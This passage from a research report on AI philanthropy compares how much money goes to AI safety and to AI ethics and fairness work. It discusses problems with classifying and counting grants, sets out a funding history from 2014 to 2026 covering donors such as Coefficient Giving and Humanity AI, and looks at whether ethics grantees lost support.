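| **Ethics total** | | **4.5** | **3.5** | **12** |
| **Safety to ethics** | | **31 to 1** | **20 to 1** | **9 to 1** |

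The ratio falls from 31 to 9 even though the grants are the same. Its size means little, because most of these grants are hard to classify and a few very large safety awards account for most of the money. Ethics has more grants than safety under all three methods.

The classification of Epoch AI's funding makes the biggest difference. Its $68 million counts as safety money only because of the funder's motive. In *Funders*, Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and says that its projects may speed AI up or slow it down. The RAND and METR award is the reverse case, since the donors have no particular interest in AI but the work is plainly about dangerous capabilities. RAND studies almost every area of policy, and the announcement doesn't give the split between the two organisations.

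Some of the activity codes are debatable. Partnership on AI (2026) describes its current work as helping workers benefit from AI, helping people tell what is real, and assessing new systems such as AI agents early enough to take precautions. The third could be safety work, but the first two are ethics. The studies of jobs look for benefits as well as harms. The Council on Foreign Relations will use its grant for analysis and public discussion of "consequential AI issues", which could include topics as different as autonomous weapons and unemployment.

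OpenAI filed the teenage research under "Safety". There the word means protecting young people from the effects of a product. It has the same meaning in the company's €500,000 programme for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which pays for age-estimation research and mental-health support, among other things. Anyone who added up everything under a "safety" heading would wrongly count both as AI safety.

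A single large award can skew the sample. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company, gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The money was unrestricted, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that few recipients specialise in technology. The recipients include dance companies and journalism organisations, though OpenAI had asked applicants for projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity. Counting all of the money as ethics funding would bring the ratio by activity down to about 2 to 1. It is better left out, because teaching people to use AI is not the same as working on its harms.

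### Errors in the amounts

Even when everyone agrees on a grant's field, the amount can be wrong, and the largest discrepancies are between pledges and payments. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the technology's risks, without saying how quickly it will spend the money. Manifund reports that by late September 2026 the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The $25 billion pledge is about 125 times the amount paid out, and both figures include money for medicine.

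Humanity AI's founders promised $500 million over five years. In 2026, the Ford Foundation announced "more than $18 million" in new grants, but $10 million of that was for an open call that had not yet started, so only $8 million had recipients. The founders may have given more, since the MacArthur Foundation says they have also committed to making grants in the initiative's priority areas. In AI safety, the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year, but Manifund says the money seems not to have materialised.

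Multi-year awards distort annual funding totals. Epoch's $68 million is about $23 million a year over three years, and its own list of donations has an entry of $22,732,096 from Coefficient for October 2026, almost exactly a third. Counting the whole award in 2026 would overstate that year's funding threefold and leave nothing for the next two years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced the safety laboratory's funding commitments for 2025, but $28.7 million of that seems to be a three-year Coefficient grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which copies the funder's record.

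If a field's income were steady, these errors would roughly cancel out, because old awards would still be paying out as new ones began. When awards are growing fast, counting each one in full at the start makes spending appear to grow faster than it does. In the sample, spreading only the Redwood and Epoch awards over their terms cuts the ratio by funder's aim from 31 to 13.

Regranting can lead to the same dollar being counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, $25.6 million over three years. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 small grants worth $9.15 million. Adding the two gives $34.75 million, but this double-counts any part of BlueDot's grants that came from Coefficient's award. A similar problem affects the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent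 AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI's contribution brought the fund to more than £27 million, or about $34 million. Adding OpenAI's contribution to the fund's total would give $41.5 million and count the $7.5 million twice.

Gifts made through advisers can also be counted twice. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the organisation directed more than $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Those donors can report the same gifts as their own. Funds that look independent may also share a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was Tallinn's vehicle until its main round of 2026, when Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. Manifund believes that the double counting in its own table doesn't change the overall picture much. That seems right for BlueDot, which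 expects to give $11 million in a year when Coefficient plans to commit more than $1 billion.

Unpublished grants are a bigger problem. Manifund found three recent awards, totalling at least $240 million, that were missing from Coefficient's public database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; the $70 million for Redwood; and $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. The database showed $240.6 million for Coefficient's main AI fund in 2026, so someone relying on it would have missed about half the money.

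In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. The programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Without a list, nobody can tell how much of the money belongs to safety, to ethics or to neither.

Relabelling can make a field appear to grow without any new money. Schmidt Sciences, which gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, now calls its AI Safety Science programme "Science of Trustworthy AI". Campos and Schiff associate "trustworthy" with the organisations that grew up around AI ethics, so a keyword search could show money moving from safety to ethics when only the programme's name had changed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is also hard to classify, because its "Fairness" track recommended $8 million in 2026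 but most of its grants go to reducing the risk of human extinction from AI.

Funders also revise their records. Coefficient's published 2025 total for its fund for other global catastrophic risk opportunities fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. There are now three figures for what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Its main AI fund lists $324 million, while its September post gives $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people). Manifund's table has $409 million because it adds the opportunities fund to the main one.

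Safety spending is harder to count at companies that build AI. An engineer who makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably may be reducing the risk of a disaster, and is certainly improving the product, so all of the engineer's salary could count as safety spending, or none of it. Donations to such companies are ambiguous in the same way. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation in 2017, when the laboratory still presented itself as focused on safety. Counting all $30 million as safety money probably means including some of what OpenAI spent on building its early systems.

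Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. By November 2025 the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million, and they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle that will put any significant return into philanthropy. That money might pay for grants, but no field has received it yet. Coefficient has since decided to give its shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. An investment could therefore be recorded first as support for AI safety and later as a gift to fight malaria.

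### A test on climate money

Published comparisons can repeat these errors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropy for reducing climate risk was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The post doesn't state that total or provide a method for calculating it.

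In 2024, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, between 22% and 37% of the implied total. The remaining $282 million to $582 million would have to come from grants outside those areas, such as AI policy work, and from other donors.

The other donors with 2024 figures gave too little to make up the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed less than $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave at most $6 million. Adding Coefficient's $168 million and the $38 million for RAND and METR brings the total to about $283 million, even if all of it went to AI safety and none was counted twice. That is $167 million below the bottom of the range. Coefficient's policy grants and smaller donors could account for some of the shortfall, but it's unclear how much.

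The comparison may still be fair. If $283 million were the whole field, climate philanthropy would have been 32 to 53 times as large, so correcting the total downwards would strengthen Coefficient's case that AI safety is short of money. But the ratio is a poor way to estimate the field's size, because "about 20" could be a rounded 15 or 25, which would widen the implied range to between $360 million and $1 billion.

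### The rule and its margin of error

Classifying grants by the activity they fund works best for studying whether money for one field displaces money for the other. If a funder's aim decided the field of all its grants, the two fields would have no donors in common by definition. That method would also miss changes in what a funder supports. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient programme of $10 million to $30 million on AI's risks and benefits for people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Part of that could be ethics money, even though Coefficient is the largest funder of AI safety.

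The rest of this report assigns each grant to the field whose work it funds. When that work could serve either field, as with interpretability, audits or general data on AI, the grant is classified by the stated purpose of the funder's programme. If the purpose is also unclear, the grant is left out of both totals. Each dollar is counted once, under its original donor, and multi-year awards are spread evenly over their terms when the funder states them. Many funders publish only their commitments, so those are used in place of payments where necessary. Pledges without a recipient and the salaries of company staff are kept separate.

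Under this rule, the ten grants total $178 million for safety and $12.5 million for ethics, a ratio of 14 to 1. Spreading the Redwood and Epoch awards and the two-year studies of jobs over their terms gives first-year totals of about $98 million for safety and $11 million for ethics, or 9 to 1.

A margin of 25% either way is reasonable for safety totals. The amounts implied by the climate comparison lie within 25% of their midpoint, and including or excluding Epoch's award changes the sample's safety total by about 25%. Coefficient's three figures for 2025 vary by less.

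Ethics totals need a wider margin, from half the stated amount to double it. In the sample, ethics money ranges from $3.5 million to $12.5 million depending only on the method used. Ordinary grants should be easier to classify than those in the sample, but one award like the OpenAI Foundation's $40.5 million could exceed even the wider margin. Both margins are judgements, not confidence intervals. With both applied, a measured ratio of 9 to 1 could mean a true ratio anywhere from about 3 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

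Forecasts are even less reliable. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* predicted about $350 million in giving for 2026 by doubling half a year's increase in a total on Longview's website. The November edition uses Longview's own target of $200 million. Comparisons within one field over several years are more reliable, because misclassifying the same kind of grant every year produces a similar error each time.

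## Philanthropy for catastrophic-risk work

In 2014, two research institutes did nearly all the world's work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million between them. In 2026, a dozen funders may give the field about $1.6 billion. No single set of records covers the years between. Several people estimated the total at different times. Some added up what organisations spent and others what foundations awarded, so part of the increase from one estimate to the next may come from a change of method.

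### From two institutes to one large foundation

The earliest yearly figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post first published on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog. It adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, counting money in the year it was spent. The 2014 total covers the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had safety programmes. The totals include corporate as well as philanthropic money, because they count researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind at roughly $300,000 each.

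The author forecast $10.5 million for 2017 and called it "a very loose guess". *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) cites the same post for a figure of about $9 million. The difference hardly matters in a series this rough, but the post came out in February 2017, so it could not have counted organisations' spending for that year.

Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 was about three times what the whole field spent that year. The institute passed money on as research grants, and AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A series of gifts would show a spike in 2015, whereas the spending series shows steady growth. Musk and other technology investors also pledged $1 billion that year to found OpenAI, a sum that Campos and Schiff say far exceeded all earlier philanthropy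 for AI safety. That sum doesn't belong in the series because it was a pledge to a laboratory that intended to build AGI.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also entered the field in 2015. According to Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, it estimated in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Its staff did not know which policies would help, or even whether tighter regulation would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. They therefore funded academic research, new institutes and training, and let recipients disagree with them and with one another. An early grant of $250,000 in 2019 went to a summer programme that some students ran as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, began with five fellows and now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, according to Coefficient Giving.

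The next estimate of the total comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. It puts funding for AI risk in 2019 at $40 million. Most of that is an annual average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, which the author used because the foundation often awards three or more years' money at once. The rest is a guess about other donors, and the estimate excludes anyone who didn't give as part of effective altruism. The average also includes the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Unless the author adjusted for that grant, it accounts for $10 million of the $40 million, and growth since 2017 was slower than it looks.

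The same estimates are relevant to the complaint that effective altruists were putting large sums into AI. In 2019, AI received 10% of the movement's money and global health received 44%. But in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, people at a meeting of the movement's leading organisations thought AI should get 28% of its money and labour combined, about twice the share 80,000 Hours estimated it was getting.

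Rising cryptocurrency prices then led to some very large gifts. In 2021, MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, about twice as much as Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total. McAleese is right to leave that gift out of his chart of the field's funding, because a donation of that size can go unspent for years. The institute's grants page for 2025 lists eight grants totalling $7.08 million, according to Manifund, though the institute also spends money on its own work.

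Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's cumulative giving at $330 million by 2023. McAleese puts it at $336 million, about 12% of everything the foundation had given away. Either total averages roughly $41 million a year over the eight years from 2016, and McAleese's figure for 2023 alone is $46 million. Annual totals varied a great deal, partly because some awards covered several years, such as the $11 million given to a Berkeley research centre in 2021 for five years. Even so, the field's main funder does not seem to have been giving much more in 2023 than in 2019.

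### The FTX Future Fund

Before 2022, some effective altruists worried that they had too much money for the number of people able to use it. *Is effective altruism growing?*, another 80,000 Hours essay, calls this a "funding overhang", which very high returns on donors' investments had made worse.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX added to it quickly. Its Future Fund opened in February 2022 and gave about $20 million to AI safety projects by June. By August, the fund's public list showed about $32 million for the field by McAleese's count, or 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. The grants included $5 million to the nonprofit Ought to build the research assistant Elicit, $1.5 million for a Cornell researcher's work on alignment theory, and $250,000 for a survey on when AI will exceed human performance.

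FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund shut down. Many organisations that had received money after 11 August had to return it. The $32 million is what the fund promised to AI safety in its first six months, and it is uncertain how much of that recipients were paid and kept. McAleese stops counting at the start of August because of the returned money, and warns that even his total is too high if the fund left many earlier grants unpaid. Organisations also lost grants they had hoped for in 2023 and later, which don't appear on any list.

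Longer-standing donors were still giving in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $4.3 million, for a total of about $80 million. McAleese also estimates that AI companies spent $32 million on their own safety teams and that universities and the US National Science Foundation contributed $11 million, but the total excludes both amounts.

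*Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) initially reported that total effective altruism funding had declined steadily after FTX collapsed. A reader calculated from the inflation-adjusted figures that grants for long-term and existential risks were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, while those for animal welfare were 23% lower. Jacco withdrew the conclusion that funding was declining after others supplied data from funders missing from the first version. With that data included, total giving no longer appeared to be falling. Other trends based on a few public databases could be wrong for the same reason.

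### The rise since 2024

Coefficient Giving's technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work received $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year and had committed $352 million in August alone. Coefficient's own post applies the $1 billion to the AI work and lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far in 2026, although Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general.

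McAleese's $46 million for 2023 and the $168 million for 2024 are not comparable enough to show that giving nearly quadrupled in a year. Coefficient reported in its March 2026 letter that it spent $46 million on technical safety alone in 2024, which matches McAleese's figure by coincidence. The other $122 million went to security and fieldbuilding, and McAleese may have counted some of that work differently or not at all. The growth after 2024 is much more certain because Coefficient measured all three years in the same way. Its spending on technical safety alone rose to $157 million in 2025.

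Few people expected this much funding. Charles (2021), in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict it. Their last estimate for 2025 was $75.5 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient committed, even though they could still submit forecasts until May of that year. For 2030 they expected $142 million.

Spreading the awards over their terms makes the rise less steep. If every award ran for two years and recipients spent half in each, Coefficient's money would have paid for about $260 million of work in 2025 and about $675 million in 2026, which is still growth of 160%.

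Other funders grew too. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than double its 2024 total. It has taken down the page giving its $200 million target for 2026 and now says only that it expects the year to be "substantially bigger" than the last. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, gave $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, though that maximum also covers animal welfare and democracy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for all its causes was $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. In its main 2026 round, the fund recommended more than twice the upper end of its forecast.

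The table compares the main estimates. The totals from 2023 onwards are sums of figures for individual funders and use Coefficient's own numbers unless otherwise noted.

| Year | $ million | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | AI Impacts | Spending by two institutes |
| 2015 | 3.3 | AI Impacts | Spending by safety organisations and company teams |
| 2016 | 6.6 | AI Impacts | The same |
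| 2017 | 10.5 | AI Impacts | The same, as a forecast |
| 2019 | 40 | 80,000 Hours | Grants from effective altruist donors, mostly a three-year average |
| 2022 | 32 | McAleese | FTX Future Fund only, February to August |
| 2023 | 80 | McAleese | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing, Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | up to 245 | Coefficient Giving, Manifund | Those three and Longview |
| 2025 | 447 | Coefficient Giving, Manifund | The same four |
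| 2025 | 566 | Manifund | Eight funders, with its higher figure for Coefficient |
| 2026 | 1,270 (expected) | Coefficient Giving, Manifund | The same four, with the Long-Term Future Fund's successor |
| 2026 | 1,600 (expected) | Manifund | Twelve funders, without the OpenAI Foundation |

The four-funder rows are the safest comparison. Giving by these funders rose by about 80% in 2025 and would nearly triple in 2026 if Longview reaches its old target. McAleese calculated that the field's funding had grown by an average of $13 million a year before this rise. Coefficient's increase in 2025 alone was 14 times that average.

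### What made donors give more

Coefficient's main explanation is that powerful AI may arrive sooner than its staff used to think. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites the rapid progress of AI models, their ability to write software with little help, the revenue of AI companies and daily use of the tools. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in the March letter that for several years he had half expected progress to slow, but each year it hadn't.

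Donors who expect transformative AI sooner have reason to spend sooner. A donor who expects it in 2045 can invest a fortune and give away the returns, but if it may come in 2029, money saved for the 2030s could arrive too late. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar today is worth more to them than one in two years.

Berger says that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's money, is eager to speed up its giving. Some of the new giving may therefore be money that the same people would have given later, as happened with British donors after disaster appeals. McAleese puts Dustin Moskovitz's wealth at more than $12 billion. At $1 billion a year for AI alone, $12 billion would last 12 years without investment returns, and less after spending on malaria nets and animal welfare. Unless the stock market rises a lot, giving can't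 keep growing at the present rate for long without other donors.

A shortage of staff time has held back giving, and Coefficient calls it the main limit on its impact. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Coefficient's grantmakers had to choose between expanding organisations they already funded and helping to start new ones, which takes far more work per dollar. Six months after Berger's warning, Coefficient expected to nearly triple its commitments.

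Coefficient now involves fewer people in its grant decisions. A typical grant needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Grants are also larger. Most of the awards above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for global catastrophic risks were made in 2026. Its public list, which omits several of the biggest grants, shows the average AI grant rising from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026. A large grant to a familiar laboratory moves more money per hour of staff time than twenty grants to recipients Coefficient doesn't know.

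Small projects still struggle to get money. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a new grant database, which its founders tested in 2026 by giving away $1 million. According to Manifund, they funded 33 of 581 applications. The founders say that billions of dollars are coming, some of it from employees of AI companies, and that the field has too few people to hand it out well.

That expectation is a reason for donors to give now. Coefficient wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money when it comes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models the potential inflow at $6.84 billion a year for AI safety in a strict sense. The model's core result has only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and most of that wealth becomes available in 2028 at the earliest. The annual figure is only about 2% of the $311 billion in assets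 behind it, so it depends heavily on guesses about how much the owners will sell, how much of the proceeds they will give away, and how much of that will go to safety. A fall in the price of AI shares would reduce both sources at once, and the collapse of FTX showed how risky it is for organisations to plan around a single industry's profits.

### Old donors and new ones

According to the July 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had long been in the field, and AI's much greater prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

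The November figures mostly support this. Manifund's table implies that giving will rise by about $1,036 million from 2025 to 2026, excluding the OpenAI Foundation. The eight funders with a 2025 figure account for 84% of the increase, including 57% from Coefficient. The other 16% comes from four entries without a 2025 figure. Two of these get at least some of their money from established donors: BlueDot Impact from Coefficient, and Lightcone Commons, a new grant round, from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. Including the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation would raise the newcomers' share to about a third.

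But an established fund can bring in new donors. Longview's growth could come from clients who had never paid for AI safety before. Coefficient's money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to about a fifth of its giving across all causes. The Astralis Foundation, which has British and Swedish branches, pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and hopes to raise about $100 million in 2026.

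A generous estimate would credit converts with all the growth at Longview, Astralis and two smaller funds started since 2023, plus a fifth of the growth at Coefficient, which together make up 38% of the overall increase. The true figure is probably lower, since many of these donors must have given to the field before. Most of the growth comes from people who were already convinced and are now giving more.

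It also leaves the field very dependent on one couple, Moskovitz and Tuna. Manifund's separate database lists more than 800 funders of AI safety, yet Coefficient supplied about 70% of the 2025 total in the table above and would supply about 62% in 2026. The smaller share may not mean that the field relies less on the couple, because Moskovitz now gives through other funds too. His $29 million contribution accounts for nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's growth in 2026, since Tallinn's part of its main round was $34.1 million, about what the whole fund gave in 2025.

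Recipients often depend on the same few sources even when they seem to have several. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the laboratory's main supporters. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its income from Open Philanthropy in 2022. If one donor changes its mind, it can therefore affect many recipients. Good Ventures has stopped funding whole categories of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and the rationalist community around MIRI, and those groups had few other funders to apply to.

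Most of the new money comes from existing donors, so it most obviously competes with their other causes. If Coefficient gave close to $1 billion in 2025, at least a third of that went to AI safety, compared with 12% of all its giving until about 2023. Berger acknowledges that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions" between causes, though nearly all its funds have larger budgets in 2026, including those for global health and farm animals.

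Coefficient does not include AI ethics among the causes it says it is expanding. Berger and Oehlsen describe a strategy that concentrates on the worst risks from AI and say they often find proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms too restrictive. An organisation that campaigns for such regulation would have to seek other funders, however much Coefficient's budget grows.

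## Philanthropy for fairness and accountability work

In the United States, groups that campaign against biased or intrusive AI get much of their money from long-established foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. European groups rely on foundations that support democracy and human rights. No one seems to have published yearly totals for this giving comparable to the estimates for AI safety, so anyone tracking it over time has to start with pledges, programme budgets and individual grants. The field's first large programme received $26 million over about six years, and its latest began in 2025 with a pledge of $500 million. It is much less clear how much actual giving has grown.

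### The record since 2017

The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran the early programme, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. It received $26 million between 2017 and 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). The donors were the Knight and Hewlett foundations, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Luminate, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. The funding averaged $4 million to $5 million a year, nearly half of what AI Impacts expected the whole AI safety field to spend in 2017.

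The Mozilla Foundation, best known for the Firefox browser, made "trustworthy AI" its main concern in 2019. *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles* (Alotta, Byrd and colleagues, 2023) puts its spending on related grants and advocacy at about $20 million a year. Some of that spending probably isn't on AI ethics in the sense used here. Mozilla's projects include an investigation of the software landlords use to reject tenants, but also Common Voice, a free collection of recorded speech in more than 100 languages for developers of voice software.

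Individual organisations received much less. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) started in 2021 with $3.7 million from five foundations. By July 2023, Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League had raised at least $1.9 million from five foundations, three of which also supported DAIR. The Kavli Foundation promised $1.5 million over five years to each of two university centres on the ethics of science, but AI is only one of their subjects.

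Two larger announcements came in 2023. In May, Knight said it would spend $30 million on a new institute at Georgetown University to advise policymakers on ethical technology. On 1 November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. They gave no timetable, but the pledge would come to more than $40 million a year if spent over five years, or more than $100 million a year if spent over two.

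| Date | Amount | Programme | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | $26 million | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | Money received |
| 2023 | About $20 million a year | Mozilla's work on trustworthy AI | Spending, including advocacy |
| May 2023 | $30 million | Knight's institute at Georgetown | Pledge |
| November 2023 | Over $200 million | Ten American foundations | Pledge, no timetable |
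| 2024 | No total | | |
| October 2025 | $500 million over five years | Humanity AI | Pledge |
| May 2026 | $8 million | Humanity AI's pooled fund | Awards |

Adding the rows would count some money twice, since foundations such as Ford and MacArthur give through joint programmes as well as directly. In the early 2020s, Mozilla and the Ethics and Governance initiative together spent about $25 million a year, if Mozilla was already spending at its 2023 rate. The true total was higher, because this excludes direct giving by Ford, MacArthur and the Open Society Foundations. The estimate for AI safety in 2019 was $40 million, so the two fields may have been much closer in size then than they are now.

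The series also depends on how the field is defined. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $75.8 million in 2025, slightly more than the $73.5 million it gave in 2024. Its recipients include the Lawyers Hub, which works on national AI policy, and a group that builds modelling tools for removing carbon through the ocean. Counting all of the foundation's grants as ethics funding would add more each year than any programme in the table except Humanity AI. The series leaves them out because much of the money pays for using AI in good causes. It also leaves out Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025, because governments and companies contribute to it alongside foundations.

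### How much of Humanity AI is new

At $100 million a year, Humanity AI would be by far the largest programme the field has had, though less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety in 2025. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) lists the programme's ten members. Omidyar and MacArthur are the chairs, and the others are the Ford, Mozilla, Kapor, Packard, Mellon, Lumina and Doris Duke foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment.

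Most of the $500 million will probably never pass through a common fund. Members contribute to a pool run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors but also make their own "aligned" grants. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and security. A foundation that already gives to several of these could meet that condition with grants it would have made anyway.

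The Mellon Foundation and its partners announced the pool's first round, worth about $18 million, on 12 May 2026. Ten organisations and the Data & Society project shared $8 million, and the rest was for the open call, which Humanity AI (2026) opened on 10 September with a deadline of 21 October. The whole round is 3.6% of the $500 million pledge, and the part with named recipients is 1.6%. At $18 million a year from 2026 to 2030, the pool would give away only 18% of the pledge.

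The rest has to come from members' own grants. The MacArthur Foundation has listed $10 million of these. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics get $2 million each, and five other organisations share $4 million. These grants and the pooled round total $28 million. The other $472 million depends on what the ten foundations give separately or add to the pool later.

MacArthur and Omidyar both describe the $500 million as "new investments", but the launch announcements don't include the ten funders' previous spending on AI, so a "new" grant might be extra money or the next grant in an old programme. If Mozilla, for example, kept spending $20 million a year and counted all of it, it would supply $100 million over five years, a fifth of the pledge, without any increase. A foundation that took part in both Humanity AI and the November 2023 pledge, which had no end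 date, could also count some of the same money towards both.

Ford Foundation's grants from around the launch are also hard to classify. In November 2025, a month after the launch, Ford approved a one-year grant of $1,015,000, *General support for AI Now's research*, but its start date was in September. In October, Ford approved $710,144 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which it had supported since 2019. Both recipients work on subjects that Humanity AI covers. If Ford counts these grants towards its share, it is probably counting support it had planned before the initiative existed.

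Some of the money is more likely to be additional. Mellon, Doris Duke and Lumina come from the arts, humanities and education, and none was a main funder of the earlier programmes. MacArthur is also paying for new activities, including a series of international meetings organised by New America. But $100 million a year is best treated as an upper limit on the increase, which could be much smaller.

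Not all of the money would go to AI ethics either. The MacArthur Foundation is setting up a separate programme, "AI Opportunity", to widen the range of people who create, use and benefit from the technology. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* covers only education, work and the arts, and excludes projects that are mainly research. A university study of bias in police face recognition would therefore be ineligible, both for its subject and because it is research. Teachers who want to write rules for AI in their schools could apply, and so could workers opposing surveillance by their employer. Awards range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the call could support between ten and 133 projects.

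Even so, some of the most prominent critics of talk about human extinction from AI have received substantial funding. MacArthur, Ford and the pooled fund have awarded AI Now a total of about $3.5 million since the launch. DAIR received $500,000 from the pooled fund.

### Grants before and after spring 2023

The table lists Ford's and MacArthur's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, and AI for the People, a smaller nonprofit that works on racial bias in technology, before and after extinction from AI became a public concern in spring 2023. For each donor, it gives the last known grant before that spring's open letter and extinction statement, then the grants made later that year and in 2025.

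| Donor and recipient | Before spring 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years | $710,144 over 2 years |
| MacArthur to Algorithmic Justice League | $25,000 for 2 months | $500,000 over 2 years | – |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over 2½ years | $1.1 million over 2 years | $1.25 million over 21 months |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1 million over 2 years | – | $800,000 over 22 months |
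| Ford to AI for the People | $300,000 | – | – |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 | $350,000 over 2 years | – |

A dash means the table has no figure, though the donor may still have given money. For example, MacArthur made a further award to DAIR by 2023.

Ford's support for the league rose most, from $114,000 a year under the 2021 grant in Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* to $443,000 a year under the grant it approved in August 2023. Its support for DAIR also grew, from $400,000 a year under Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* to $550,000 a year under a grant approved that same August. Neither of the two foundations abandoned these critics when warnings of human extinction from AI filled the news.

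The 2023 grants are weak evidence against slower or less obvious displacement, however, because foundations take months to decide on grants. Ford lists July 2023 as the start of the league's grant, so its staff had probably begun work on it before the extinction statement of 30 May. MacArthur's records give only the year, so its 2023 grants could have preceded the open letter in March. Ford had also committed in 2021 to support the league until March 2026, regardless of any later change in its trustees' views on the subject.

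Another problem is the choice of recipients, since Gebru and Buolamwini were among the people quoted most often in the dispute. The quarrel may have helped them raise money while a less famous group, such as one working on welfare software in a single city, lost a grant that nobody reported. The table also cannot show what Ford would have given without the extinction statement. ChatGPT had already made the public interested in AI, so support for AI's critics might have grown even faster without the statement.

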